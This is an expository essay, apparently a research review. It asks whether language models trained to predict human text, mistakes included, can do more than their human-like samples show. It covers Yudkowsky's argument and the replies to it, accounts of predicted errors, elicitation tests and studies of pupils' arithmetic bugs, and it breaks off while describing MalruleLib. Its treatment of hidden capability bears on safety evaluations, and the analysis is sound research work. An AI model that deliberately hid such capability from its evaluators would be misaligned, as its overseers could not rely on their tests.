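# Modeling human errors and the capability hidden behind human-level samples

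## What a text predictor is trained to do, and what its samples show

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, gradually adjusting it to give higher probability to whatever the author wrote next. This writing contains many typos, bad arguments and false beliefs, and developers train the model to predict these too, so where an author misspelled a word, the model scores well for predicting the misspelling.

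Text sampled from a good predictor contains human mistakes at roughly human rates, so it looks like the work of a person who is not especially gifted. This makes it hard to judge from the samples how capable the model is. Predicting a mistake is a different task from making one, and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that it can be harder. If he is right, a model whose output looks merely human may be able to do much more than its samples show.

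The issue also arises outside text. A predictor is any model trained to assign probabilities to what comes next in a record of human behavior, such as the next piece of a sentence or the next move of a chess game. *Playing Dumb* (2026), for instance, examines a chess model built to match human play at a given level, including the blunders.

### Tokens and log loss

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model). A common word is often a single token, while a rarer string is split into several. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which becomes D, EEP, SEE and K. Given a passage, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, which is called next-token prediction. To produce a longer text, a program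 picks one token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

The training penalty, log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 nats if it gave it 0.05. The loss is zero at a probability of 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero, so training heavily penalizes a model for ruling out something that people do write.

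Suppose that 30% of authors misspell "definitely" as "definately", that nothing in the earlier text shows which authors will do it, and that the choice of spelling is a single token. The model must assign one probability to the misspelling, and its average loss depends on that probability as follows.

| Probability given to the misspelling | Loss when the author misspells | Loss when the author spells correctly | Average loss |
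|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| 5% | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The loss is lowest when the model gives the misspelling a probability of exactly 30%, the true rate. Even then the loss is not zero, because authors differ and the model can't tell them apart. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) states the general rule that average loss equals the entropy of the text (its unpredictability) plus a term for the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. In the example, the entropy is 0.61 nats. A model that gives the misspelling only 5% has an additional loss of 0.32 nats because it overestimates how well people spell. The formula has no term for whether a word is correct or a sentence is true.

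### Calibration, and why samples look human

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance, on 80% of the days for which she gave 80%, and so on. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. Kalai and colleagues note that even a model with no knowledge of the language can pass their calibration check by giving every string the same probability.

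A sample is an output picked at random according to the model's own probabilities, unaltered. Engineers call this sampling at temperature 1. Temperature is a setting that sharpens the probabilities when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1. If the model gives "definately" a probability of 30%, then 30% of its samples contain "definately". If the model is also calibrated, 30% of human authors write it that way. The samples therefore contain the error at the human rate, regardless of how the model arrived at the probability.

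Most of what follows depends on that last point, so here is a second calculation. Suppose half of the writers are careless and misspell the word 55% of the time, while the careful half misspell it 5% of the time. Model A cannot distinguish the two groups and always gives the misspelling a probability of 30%. Model B picks up signs of carelessness in the earlier text and gives 55% or 5% accordingly. Both models are calibrated, and both misspell the word in 30% of their samples overall, but B's average loss is 0.44 nats and A's is 0.61. To see the difference in their samples, a reader has to check which passages the misspellings follow, not just count them.

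Now suppose a Model C works out the correct spelling, estimates from the passage how the author learned English, derives the likely slip from these, and ends with the same probabilities as B on every passage. No number of samples could distinguish B from C. The blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that next-token prediction describes how a model came to be but leaves open what goes on inside it. It cites a study of how Claude predicts line breaks, in which Anthropic researchers found that the model represents quantities such as its position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves, a method that the line breaks alone would not reveal.

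There is a good argument that training pushes real models toward calibration. If a model puts too much total probability on some group of outputs, scaling that group down slightly and adjusting the rest so that everything still sums to one lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss at the start of this rescaling equals the size of the miscalibration, so a model that no small rescaling can improve has no miscalibration of this kind. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the reasoning from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. A model that puts 70% on its top answer but is right only 60% of the time could lower its loss by shifting probability away from that answer. They treat it as plausible, but do not fully prove, that training makes such easy improvements.

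Measurements mostly support the training argument. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions at the end of the prediction stage. Nakkiran and colleagues drew many answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of answers in the largest group with how often that answer was right. On four sets of questions, models trained only on prediction were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Both tests use questions with an answer key, so they compare confidence with correctness, whereas the spelling example compares confidence with how often people err. The training argument covers both comparisons, but these tests directly support only the first.

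The match between samples and human text weakens as samples get longer. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, gave models 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and let them continue for up to about a thousand tokens. The models' uncertainty about the next token kept climbing on their own text, while their loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly. Uncertainty climbs because an odd token becomes part of the passage and makes the next prediction worse. Scale helps very little with prose and more with code. At a rate close to the one they measured for prose, cutting the problem tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

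The second limit is that samples contain errors no human made. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model will invent facts that it had no way to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every birthday in the text is correct. A false statement in a sample can therefore be a copy of a common human error or the result of a gap in what the model has learned, and a reader can't tell which from the sample alone.

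### Prediction, samples and latent capability

How well a model predicts, how good its samples are, and what someone could get it to do are separate things that are easy to confuse.

Language models surpassed people at predicting text before they could write as well as people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports a game in which 60 people guessed passages from the web one token at a time, making 18,530 guesses in total. They named the right token 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3 still beat every player. Practice made little difference, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses stayed between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap probably comes from the awkwardness of tokens, since it narrowed considerably when the researchers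 counted only whole words. But the same people could write more coherent text than GPT-2, which also predicts better than they do. Writing well takes only one good continuation, while predicting well requires sensible probabilities for all the plausible ones, including those a good writer would never choose.

A change can also improve a model's samples while making its predictions worse. Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.8 in steps. This made long outputs steadier, but each step raised the log loss on human text, meaning the model became worse at predicting what people write.

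A latent capability is something a model can be brought to do without being taught it, but that does not show in its ordinary samples. If 95% of writers answer a question wrongly, a calibrated predictor continuing their text will also answer it wrongly in about 95% of samples. The model may have learned only the popular answer, or it may compute the right answer on the way to predicting the wrong one. The log loss and the samples are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires elicitation, which is any method of bringing out latent capability, such as changing the prompt, sampling repeatedly, directly altering the model's internal states, or briefly training it further.

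### From base models to the systems of 2026

Everything so far concerns base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. Few people use them directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train them further. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and developers reward the desirable ones and penalize the rest, based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer. According to the report, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from these later stages and from extra computation when the model is used.

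Leading systems in late 2026 are thus no longer pure predictors, and the spelling calculation does not apply to them as it stands. Reinforcement learning does not reward a model for reproducing the public's mistakes at the right frequency. It also worsens calibration, as Nakkiran and colleagues found and OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 show. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%. The accuracy gain is suggestive, but on its own it does not show whether tuning taught the models something or drew out what they could already do.

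The question still matters for two reasons. Later training stages start from a base model and can use whatever it learned from prediction, and judgments about what a model can do still rest largely on its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that performance depends heavily on the particular test examples and prompt, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a capability claim that omits how researchers elicited the capability is only a claim about one test configuration. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the full-text articles on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether the mode was on. These findings show that a poor output is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, but they don't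 show that training on human text, in particular, hides ability. Old models and missing tools account for much of the gap that *Frontier Lag* describes.

The remaining questions are whether a model that reproduces human errors could do better, and how to test this. We first state the claim precisely and give the case against it. We then sort human errors by what it takes to predict them, and set a baseline for "hidden" so that a test could show that no capability is hidden. Four tests follow: drawing the outputs differently, telling the model something different about the author, reading its internal states, and training it briefly. Their results bear on human imitation, a safety strategy of building an AI that does only what a human would do in its place and relying on that to limit what it can do.

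## The argument that predicting an error takes more than making it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, published *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in April 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate about the post has also taken place. He was answering a common argument that a language model has no reason to become more capable than people, because it learns to imitate text that people wrote. His answer covers any model that learns by predicting text, not just the GPT series. LessWrong lists dozens of later posts and comments that cite his post, including *Implications Of Predicting The Next Token* from May 2026.

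### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky makes his case mostly through examples. As a list of steps, it looks like this:

1. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to what people actually wrote, including their mistakes.
2. What people write depends on what they know, want and misunderstand, and on events in the world. A model that can predict these causes will predict the text better.
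3. Predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it.
4. Someone who can foresee another person's mistakes can also act them out without being prone to them.
5. Therefore training keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached human ability (from 1 to 3), and human mistakes in a model's samples don't show that its ability is merely human (from 4).

The second step builds on a remark by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Yudkowsky reports him as saying that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". Some of these processes are far outside the author's mind. A scientific paper's results section depends on how the experiment came out, and a news story depends on the day's events, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

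The argument depends most on its third step, and Yudkowsky's clearest examples of that step don't involve errors. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Its author picks 101 and 103, multiplies them, and writes "10403, 101, 103". A model reading from left to right gets 10403 first, so it has to factor the number to predict what comes next. If all the primes on the page have three digits, there are 143 candidates, and a model that can't factor and treats them as equally likely has a loss of 4.96 nats on the first prime. A model that can factor only has to guess which of the two primes comes first, so its loss is 0.69 nats. Training therefore rewards the ability to factor, which the author never used.

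His other example is a page of hashes. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters, and a good one is easy to run but practically impossible to reverse. If the page lists each hash before its original text, the predictor has to reverse the function to predict the text, while the author only had to run it.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT to factor large numbers. The examples only need to show that no law limits a predictor to the intelligence of whoever produced the text, and they do. But they work because the text gives a result before what produced it. A commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that if a record always followed the order of cause and effect, a predictor trained on it would end up no better than the process that produced it. Errors usually do follow that order. A pupil reads a problem, makes a mistake, and writes down the wrong answer.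 The model doesn't have to run a calculation backwards to predict that answer, but it can't see the cause of the error, which is in the pupil's head.

Yudkowsky gives a separate example for hidden causes. Someone asks you to make up random words, and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A hypothetical mind that hears the first three words, and has perhaps read everything you ever posted on social media, gives "mongo" a 20% chance of coming next. Its loss on that word is 1.61 nats, while a predictor that gave "mongo" one chance in a million would have a loss of 13.8. Predicting "mongo" that well would take a very detailed understanding of you, although saying it took no particular ability, since any noise would have done. Yudkowsky says explicitly that GPTs are not at this level.

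He draws the same contrast for errors, between the person who makes them and an outside mind that knows the person well enough to predict them. Suppose this outside mind is an actress playing the person on stage. She predicts the errors and performs them, but it would be silly to conclude that she is as error-prone as her character.

The distinction in Yudkowsky's title between predicting and imitating is weaker than his examples. His model of imitation is the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces outputs and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. To produce a convincing product and its prime factors, the first network can choose any two primes and multiply them. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), objects that continuing a given text convincingly is even harder than predicting it. If the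 text already contains the product, the network has to supply the right factors and can't spread its probability over many candidates. Christiano also suspects that most people who say "imitation" just mean next-token training.

### Whether human authors set a ceiling

An earlier LessWrong post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, gives a simpler argument that training doesn't limit a model to human ability, and it doesn't involve errors. It argues that the whole universe shapes the text on the internet, including the humans who type it. If the training text includes games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, a model that played as well as Stockfish would predict those games better, regardless of who typed them in.

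The post gives two definitions of learning chess in this sense. Either some circuit in the network works as a chess engine, or someone could build a short, fast engine by repeatedly asking the model for Stockfish's next move. The second definition can apply even if nobody has looked inside the network. The post also states that a real model may never learn superhuman chess, because its architecture may not allow it. It claims only that "humans wrote all the text" doesn't rule it out.

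That much is convincing, but it relies on text that records something superhuman. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post imagines a future GPT trained on every human chess game but no computer games. The commenter argues that the model would need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict Magnus Carlsen, for years the world's top-rated player, but that it would still be learning human chess and the chess engine Stockfish would crush it. Another commenter replies that many game records name the winner before listing the moves, so a good enough predictor could produce superhuman play if asked for a game that White wins. The first commenter is not persuaded and calls this pattern matching on human games.

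If the training text comes only from people, any pressure on a predictor to surpass them must come from the difficulty of predicting what they will do, including the errors they will make. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 restatement of the argument, uses the example of doctors writing up their cases. Predicting what comes next in the notes can be much harder than writing them, so training can keep rewarding improvement even after the predictor is as capable as the smartest doctor.

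### Kulveit: a limited predictor spends its effort where it pays

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, agrees that training has no human ceiling but thinks that much of Yudkowsky's reasoning fails to support this. Kulveit argues that every real predictor has limited computing resources, so what matters is how it uses them to reduce its prediction error, a problem he calls cognitive economy. In his view, we can learn very little about this from what the loss function would reward in principle. People would also profit from predicting lottery numbers, but that doesn't mean they can.

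With some simplification, Kulveit divides errors into systematic and random ones. A pupil makes a systematic error if she adds fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms, so that she has written 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 and 1/4 + 2/5 = 3/9. To predict what she will write for 3/7 + 2/9, a model can add the tops, add the bottoms, and get 5/16. The right answer, 41/63, takes more work to find and doesn't help with the prediction. This method is called emulation because it predicts an error by running the same flawed steps that produced it. Kulveit thinks it is often the simplest way to predict a systematic error.

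He thinks random errors are not worth predicting. He compares a mind that could foresee them to one that could foresee the lottery, and he places the mind that predicts "mongo" in "the realm of weird and incomprehensible Gods". He thinks the example misleads people because it replaces a system moderately hard to understand with one that nobody can understand.

A rough calculation shows how strongly training can favor small improvements on common tokens over large improvements on rare errors. Suppose some kind of error occurs once in a million tokens, and modeling its cause would reduce the loss by 0.5 nats each time. The average reduction is 0.0000005 nats per token. Suppose also that one token in twenty is a comma, and that the model could predict commas better by 0.001 nats. That would reduce the average loss by a hundred times as much, so if the network has room for only one of these improvements,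 training will favor the one for commas.

Large networks still have the capacity to learn many rare things. Another commenter under the post notes that the loss counts every token equally, so predicting "rainy" after "It was a" matters as much as predicting the answer to a test question. People judge models on the small part of text they care about, and GPT-4 came to rival people on that part even though its training gave it no special weight. The commenter takes this as a sign that human-centered benchmarks greatly underestimate such models. It also means that a model may still have learned something that reduces its average loss very little.

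Emulation doesn't remove the need for extra ability either. The pupil follows her rule without knowing that it is one of several, while the model has to work out from two earlier answers which rule she follows. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about "mongo" when he says that working out exactly who is talking is noticeably harder than the talking. He compares it to predicting how a flint handaxe will chip, which nobody does by becoming like a handaxe in general and then picking which one to be. But recognizing a faulty method is a different skill from adding fractions. A model could recognize faulty methods better than any teacher and still never compute 41/63. Step 3 can therefore be true of the pupil's error even if the model doesn't know the right answer.

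Yudkowsky's replies to Kulveit concern a different passage, in which Yudkowsky called the training task harder than being an actual human. Kulveit objects that brains are predictors too, and that predicting the activity of the light receptors in someone's eye is, in the limit, as hard as predicting the internet. (The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws a close parallel between next-token training and predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input.) Yudkowsky answers that he meant only that being human is not enough to do the model's task.

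Kulveit finds this true but uninformative. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which no person can remember, but that doesn't make it a more capable mind. People could not predict text as well as GPT-4, which would itself fail at the task of being human. Yudkowsky agrees that an abstract comparison of the two tasks would be false, but denies having made one. So "harder than being human" doesn't measure how capable a text predictor is, though the claim that the predictor has no ceiling still stands.

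### Christiano: in order to predict people, or by predicting them

Christiano agrees that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, that it will think in ways very unlike humans, and that in the limit it would become much smarter than they are. But he asks whether the model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say. The loss function alone doesn't settle this. In the second case, the model has copied useful steps of human reasoning and reaches correct conclusions for the same reasons people do.

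Christiano suggests comparing two ways for a model to forecast how a news story will turn out. It can predict the outcome directly, or it can predict the words of a person reasoning through the question step by step. If the second forecast is better, a significant part of the model's ability comes from predicting human reasoning. He expects each method to do better in some respects. The model has picked up a lot of unstated knowledge about news stories that people lack, which helps the direct forecast. For most economically relevant tasks, though, he thinks imitating human steps is the most useful approach.

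This gives a second argument for Kulveit's conclusion about errors. A model that reasons by reproducing human steps can also reproduce the wrong ones. It then reaches the wrong conclusion through that reasoning, without also computing a better answer. Christiano grants that copying human steps would be almost useless to a model near the limit of perfect prediction. But he expects AI to transform the world well before then, so the question remains empirical for the models people actually build.

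He also doubts that we can learn much from how difficult a task is. Suppose that in a version of rock-paper-scissors, you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A program that wins 33% of the time after training on this game has learned nothing from the encrypted message and plays no better than someone guessing. It would score the same if the encryption were twice as strong, so we can't infer what the program can do from the difficulty of perfect play.

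A defender of the post replies that it was written for people who haven't thought about the subject as much as Christiano has. The defender has met skilled Google engineers who believed that even a huge network must stop at human-level intelligence because the internet is human-level, and who changed their minds when they heard the hash example. The two sides are compatible, since the engineers were wrong about what the task requires, and Christiano's program shows why knowing what it requires doesn't tell us what a particular model can do.

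### A claim about the training task or about the trained model

In LessWrong's yearly review of older posts, some reviewers complained that this post moves from one claim to the other without justification. One of them asks whether it is a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim but defends only a modest one when challenged. The bold claim, made in the title, is that GPTs *are* predictors, not imitators. The modest one is that their training task is a prediction task, which is all that the examples support. The reviewer also questions Yudkowsky's suggestion that GPTs probably won't think like humans because their task is "different from and harder than" being human. A different task might well lead to different thinking, but it is unclear why a harder one would. Another review calls the argument "locally invalid", meaning that a particular step doesn't follow even though the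 conclusion is correct.

Defenders answer that the post was only about the incentive. A model at roughly human ability can still lower its loss by getting better at inference, so training still pushes it to do so. How low the loss could go in theory and whether any given system gets there are separate questions. Yudkowsky confirmed a reading along these lines, in which predicting text is harder than being human in the same way that computing digits of pi or playing chess is. People aren't perfect at these tasks either, and optimizing an AI for any of them gives no guarantee that it will stop at human competence. This is true, and many people get it wrong. But if it holds for practically every task, it isn't specific to predicting human errors.

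The post's title and last line also invite a dispute about words. The last line rejects "simulators", a term from an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus for predictive models that can be used to generate text. Several commenters see no conflict between predicting and simulating, because the same network predicts each token and simulates a writer when someone samples from it repeatedly. Calling the network a predictor or a simulator leaves open whether it works out the right answer along the way.

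*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) disputes a stronger version of this argument, which holds that next-token prediction could lead directly to superintelligence because its limit is the ability to predict everything. Supporters of that version reasoned that a model has to learn arithmetic to continue "5 + 4 =", and hoped that it might one day continue "The solution to alignment is:" with a real solution. But people nearly always follow "5 + 4 =" with 9, whereas they follow the second prompt with whatever they happen to believe. An accurate predictor would do the same, even if it could work out something better.

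McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, addresses step 1, at the other end of the argument. He accepts that a base model behaves as a next-token predictor but points out that reinforcement learning makes a token more likely because it belonged to a sequence that earned a high reward, not because it came next in an existing text. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies to base models and to whatever later systems inherit from them.

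Even in base models, an incentive to develop an ability leads to that ability only if the network can carry out the computation in the steps it has, the gain in loss is large enough to compete with everything else worth learning, and training finds the solution. An exchange between two LessWrong users, dxu and habryka, in *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, shows how easily people overlook these conditions. dxu asks whether a model trained on human text would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output mirrored human output. habryka strongly predicts that it would develop many vastly superhuman capabilities, and names memorizing facts, predicting text and writing code quickly. Those advantages are real, but they can be observed from outside the model, and they don't show that a model which writes the wrong answer, 5/16, has worked out the right one, 41/63.

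### Three accounts of a predicted error

Suppose a model correctly predicts a human error, such as the pupil's next wrong answer. At least three different things could be going on inside it:

- **Account A:** the model represents the right answer, 41/63, and outputs the wrong one because it expects this pupil to get it wrong. This is Yudkowsky's actress.
- **Account B:** the model emulates the flawed process. It adds the tops, adds the bottoms, and never computes 41/63.
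- **Account C:** the model knows only how often such errors occur. It may have seen many pupils write 2/5 after 1/2 + 1/3, and it may know that pupils who have made two mistakes tend to make a third. It has no method that would produce 5/16 for a sum it has never seen. The program that wins a third of its games of encrypted rock-paper-scissors is in the same position.

Uncertainty about the author gives account A some support. If the model assigns a 60% probability to the pupil having learned the proper method since her last answer, the best forecast puts 60% on 41/63 and 40% on 5/16, so the model has to compute both. As the pupil gives more wrong answers, the probability of 41/63 should shrink, but nothing forces the network to stop computing it. A standard language model does the same amount of computation for every token, so leaving out the right answer wouldn't save any time. Kulveit's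 argument from economy still counts against account A where the author's errors are obvious from the start, or where the right answer is much harder to compute than the wrong one.

The accounts lead to different expectations for the four tests.

| Test | Account A: right answer represented | Account B: flawed process emulated | Account C: only frequency known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw outputs differently, for example at a lower temperature | The error stays wherever the model strongly expects the author to err | The error stays, because it is the likeliest output | Slips that are rarer than the right answer disappear, and common errors stay |
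| Tell the model that the author is more skilled | Right answers appear, including on new problems | Right answers appear only if the model learned the sound method from other authors | The error rate moves to that of the new group, with no gain on new problems |
| Read the internal states | Researchers find the right answer while the model outputs the wrong one | Researchers find the steps of the flawed method but not the right answer | Researchers find signs of how error-prone the author is, but no working for either answer |
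| Train briefly on right answers | A few examples suffice, and the gain extends to problems unlike them | Learning is fast if the sound method exists elsewhere in the model, and slow otherwise | Learning is as slow as for a new skill |

Changing how outputs are drawn can't distinguish account A from account B, because 5/16 can have the same high probability under both. This test is better at finding the errors account C describes, where the right answer is already the most common output and the mistakes are scattered around it.

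Changing the description of the author is more informative but has a similar weakness. A base model's training data includes text by teachers as well as pupils, so the model has probably learned the proper way to add fractions. If it writes 41/63 when the prompt describes the author as a teacher, it has a latent capability, but this doesn't show that it had worked out 41/63 when it was predicting the pupil. Brief training has the same problem, since it may draw on a method that the model learned from other authors and never used for this pupil.

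The difference between accounts A and B matters a great deal for Yudkowsky's argument, and for any safety strategy that relies on a model being limited to what people can do. It may not matter to someone who only wants to know what the model can do, because the model can add fractions either way. Under account B, the model learned to add fractions from people who add them correctly, and learning to predict mistakes contributed nothing to that ability. Predicting errors could have pushed the model to work out more than the person who made them only if account A is right. Of the four tests, reading the internal states addresses this question most directly, because it examines the model while it is predicting the error.

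For a single model, the correct account can also differ from one error to another. The model might predict typing slips only from their frequency, emulate the pupil's way of adding fractions, and represent the truth about a popular myth that was both repeated and debunked thousands of times in its training data. A result for one kind of error may therefore not hold for others, and which accounts are possible depends partly on how predictable the error is.

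## Sorting human errors by what it takes to predict them

In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published a study of "bugs", their term for the mistakes that children make in procedures such as subtraction. A pupil with one of these bugs always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger. Given 52 − 38, she takes 2 from 8, then 3 from 5, and writes 26 instead of 14.

Anyone who has seen her earlier work can predict this answer. Other wrong answers to the same problem are harder or impossible to predict. Her mistake is a systematic error, one that many people make for the same reason. An idiosyncratic error is particular to one person, and only someone who knows that person's habits can predict it. A random slip can't be predicted, however much one knows about the person who made it.

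### A procedure for classifying errors

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, set a strict test for whether an error follows a rule at all. To say that a pupil has a certain bug is to predict the digits of her wrong answers, as well as which problems she will get wrong. They accept a bug only if it generates her answers to an entire test. They call any error that passes systematic, whether one child makes it or thousands do, so the three-way division needs one more question. The whole procedure looks like this:

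1. Collect several answers by the same person, right ones included.
2. Look for a rule that reproduces the exact wrong answers.
3. Use the rule to predict her answers to new problems. If no rule survives this, class the error as a random slip for the time being.
4. If a rule does survive, look for it in other people's work. If many of them follow it, the error is systematic. If nobody else does, it is idiosyncratic.

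We can tell from an answer which method a pupil used only if the right method and the bug give different answers to that problem. For 58 − 32, both give 26. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) makes the general point that correct answers remove the signal that misconception classifiers rely on.

Step 3 includes "for the time being" because people give up on finding a rule too early. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy whose arithmetic seemed random to his teacher for much of the school year, and at first to the researchers too. Then they noticed that his answers contained many ones. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. For 2975 + 1828 he wrote 3191: 5 + 8 is 13, so he wrote 1; 7 + 2 is 9; 9 + 8 is 17, so he wrote 1 again; and 2 + 1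 is 3. The sum came from a word problem, and the teacher, who saw only the answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

Some errors may have no rule behind them. Brown and VanLehn had analyzed several thousand tests by 1980 and were finding few new bugs, but they accepted that slips also occur. Orey and Burton (1992) report in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that the programs built to diagnose subtraction errors failed on about half of the children they analyzed. Some of those children may have been following rules that nobody had thought of, and others may not have been following any rule.

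### What a predictor gains by modeling the cause

Suppose that 70% of pupils answer 52 − 38 with 14, 20% write 26, and the remaining 10% are split evenly among 20 other answers (0.5% each). A predictor that uses only these frequencies has an average loss of 1.10 nats. When a pupil writes 26, its loss is 1.61 nats.

Now suppose a pupil's earlier answers reveal the bug, so the predictor gives 26 a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining probability as before. Its average loss on that pupil is 0.62 nats. Nearly all of this comes from her occasional slips, because the loss is only 0.11 when she answers 26. If the predictor had ignored her earlier work, its average loss on her, slips included, would have been 1.98.

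A predictor needs little earlier work to tell whether a pupil has the bug. The frequencies above fit a class in which seven pupils in nine know the right method, two in nine have the bug, and everyone slips 10% of the time. If a pupil has already written 63 − 29 = 46, which is the answer the bug gives, the probability that she has the bug rises from 22% to 98%, because someone who knows the right method would hardly ever write 46 by accident.

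The same problem can produce an error of each kind.

| Kind of error | Answer to 52 − 38 | Loss if the predictor knows only frequencies | Loss if it also models the cause | What modeling the cause requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 26, from the bug | 1.61 | 0.11 | A method that many pupils share, and signs that this pupil uses it |
| Idiosyncratic | 19, from a pupil who misreads her own 8s as 3s | 5.30 | 0.11 | A record of this pupil's work |
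| Random slip | 17, from a lapse of attention | 5.30 | 5.30 | Nothing would help |

Predicting the idiosyncratic error reduces loss the most per occurrence, by 5.2 nats. But if only one answer in 200 comes from this pupil's handwriting, the reduction averages 0.026 nats per answer, while knowing who has the common bug reduces the average loss for the whole class from 1.10 to 0.62. What the predictor learns about her 8s also doesn't help it predict the next pupil's answers. By Kulveit's argument from economy, a limited network should mostly fail to predict such errors, except when the habit recurs within one text and the network can copy the earlier instance without modeling its cause.

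A predictor can still learn how often random slips happen and which wrong answers they tend to produce. If half of the slips on 52 − 38 were off by one, giving 13 or 15, knowing this would lower the average loss by 0.05 nats. Slips are also the easiest errors to remove by averaging over many outputs, because they rarely produce the same wrong answer.

How much does the predictor need to know about subtraction itself? Suppose the problem is new, so the predictor can't have memorized the answers, and suppose it spreads its remaining probability evenly over the answers it can't tell apart.

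| What the predictor can do | Average loss over the class |
|---|---|
| Run the bug, but not the right method | 2.94 |
| Run the right method, but not the bug | 1.52 |
| Run both, without knowing who is writing | 1.10 |
| Run both, and recognize which pupils have the bug | 0.62 |

A model can predict that a pupil with the bug will write 26 without knowing the right answer. To predict the whole class, it needs both the buggy method and the right one, and to do this well it must also judge who is writing. Training on a mixed population therefore rewards a model for being able to work out 14, but that reward comes from the pupils who write 14. Adding the right method to a model that has only the bug lowers the prediction loss by 1.8 nats, whereas adding the bug to a model that has only the right method lowers it by 0.4. This fits account B from the previous section, in which the model emulates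 the flawed process.

Errors might contribute more than this if a network stores them as changes to the correct procedure. Brown and VanLehn found that nearly all bugs are small variations on that procedure. On their theory, a pupil who is missing a piece of the procedure gets stuck and invents a repair. For instance, a pupil who never learned to borrow can't take 8 from 2, so she takes 2 from 8 and carries on. VanLehn recalls in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that the variety of bugs was surprisingly large. A network with limited capacity might therefore do better to store subtraction once, with a list of changes to it, than to store every bug separately. Its ability to predict errors would then depend on its ability to represent the correct method, even if it never computed the correct answer, 14, while predicting the pupil's 26. This is speculative, because it applies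 a theory about children to networks.

Judging who is writing may be the hardest part. Brown, Burton and colleagues thought that diagnosing what is wrong with a pupil's method is much harder than doing the sum, which supports Yudkowsky's third step.

### How well language models predict pupils' wrong answers

*MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 documented misconceptions into small programs that generate the wrong answers, and uses them to test nine language models. Each model sees one wrong answer by an imaginary pupil and has to predict the same pupil's answer to another problem. One pupil believes that √(a² + b²) equals a + b, so she evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and gets 13. The next problem asks how far someone is from the start after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north, and the model should predict that the pupil will answer 11.

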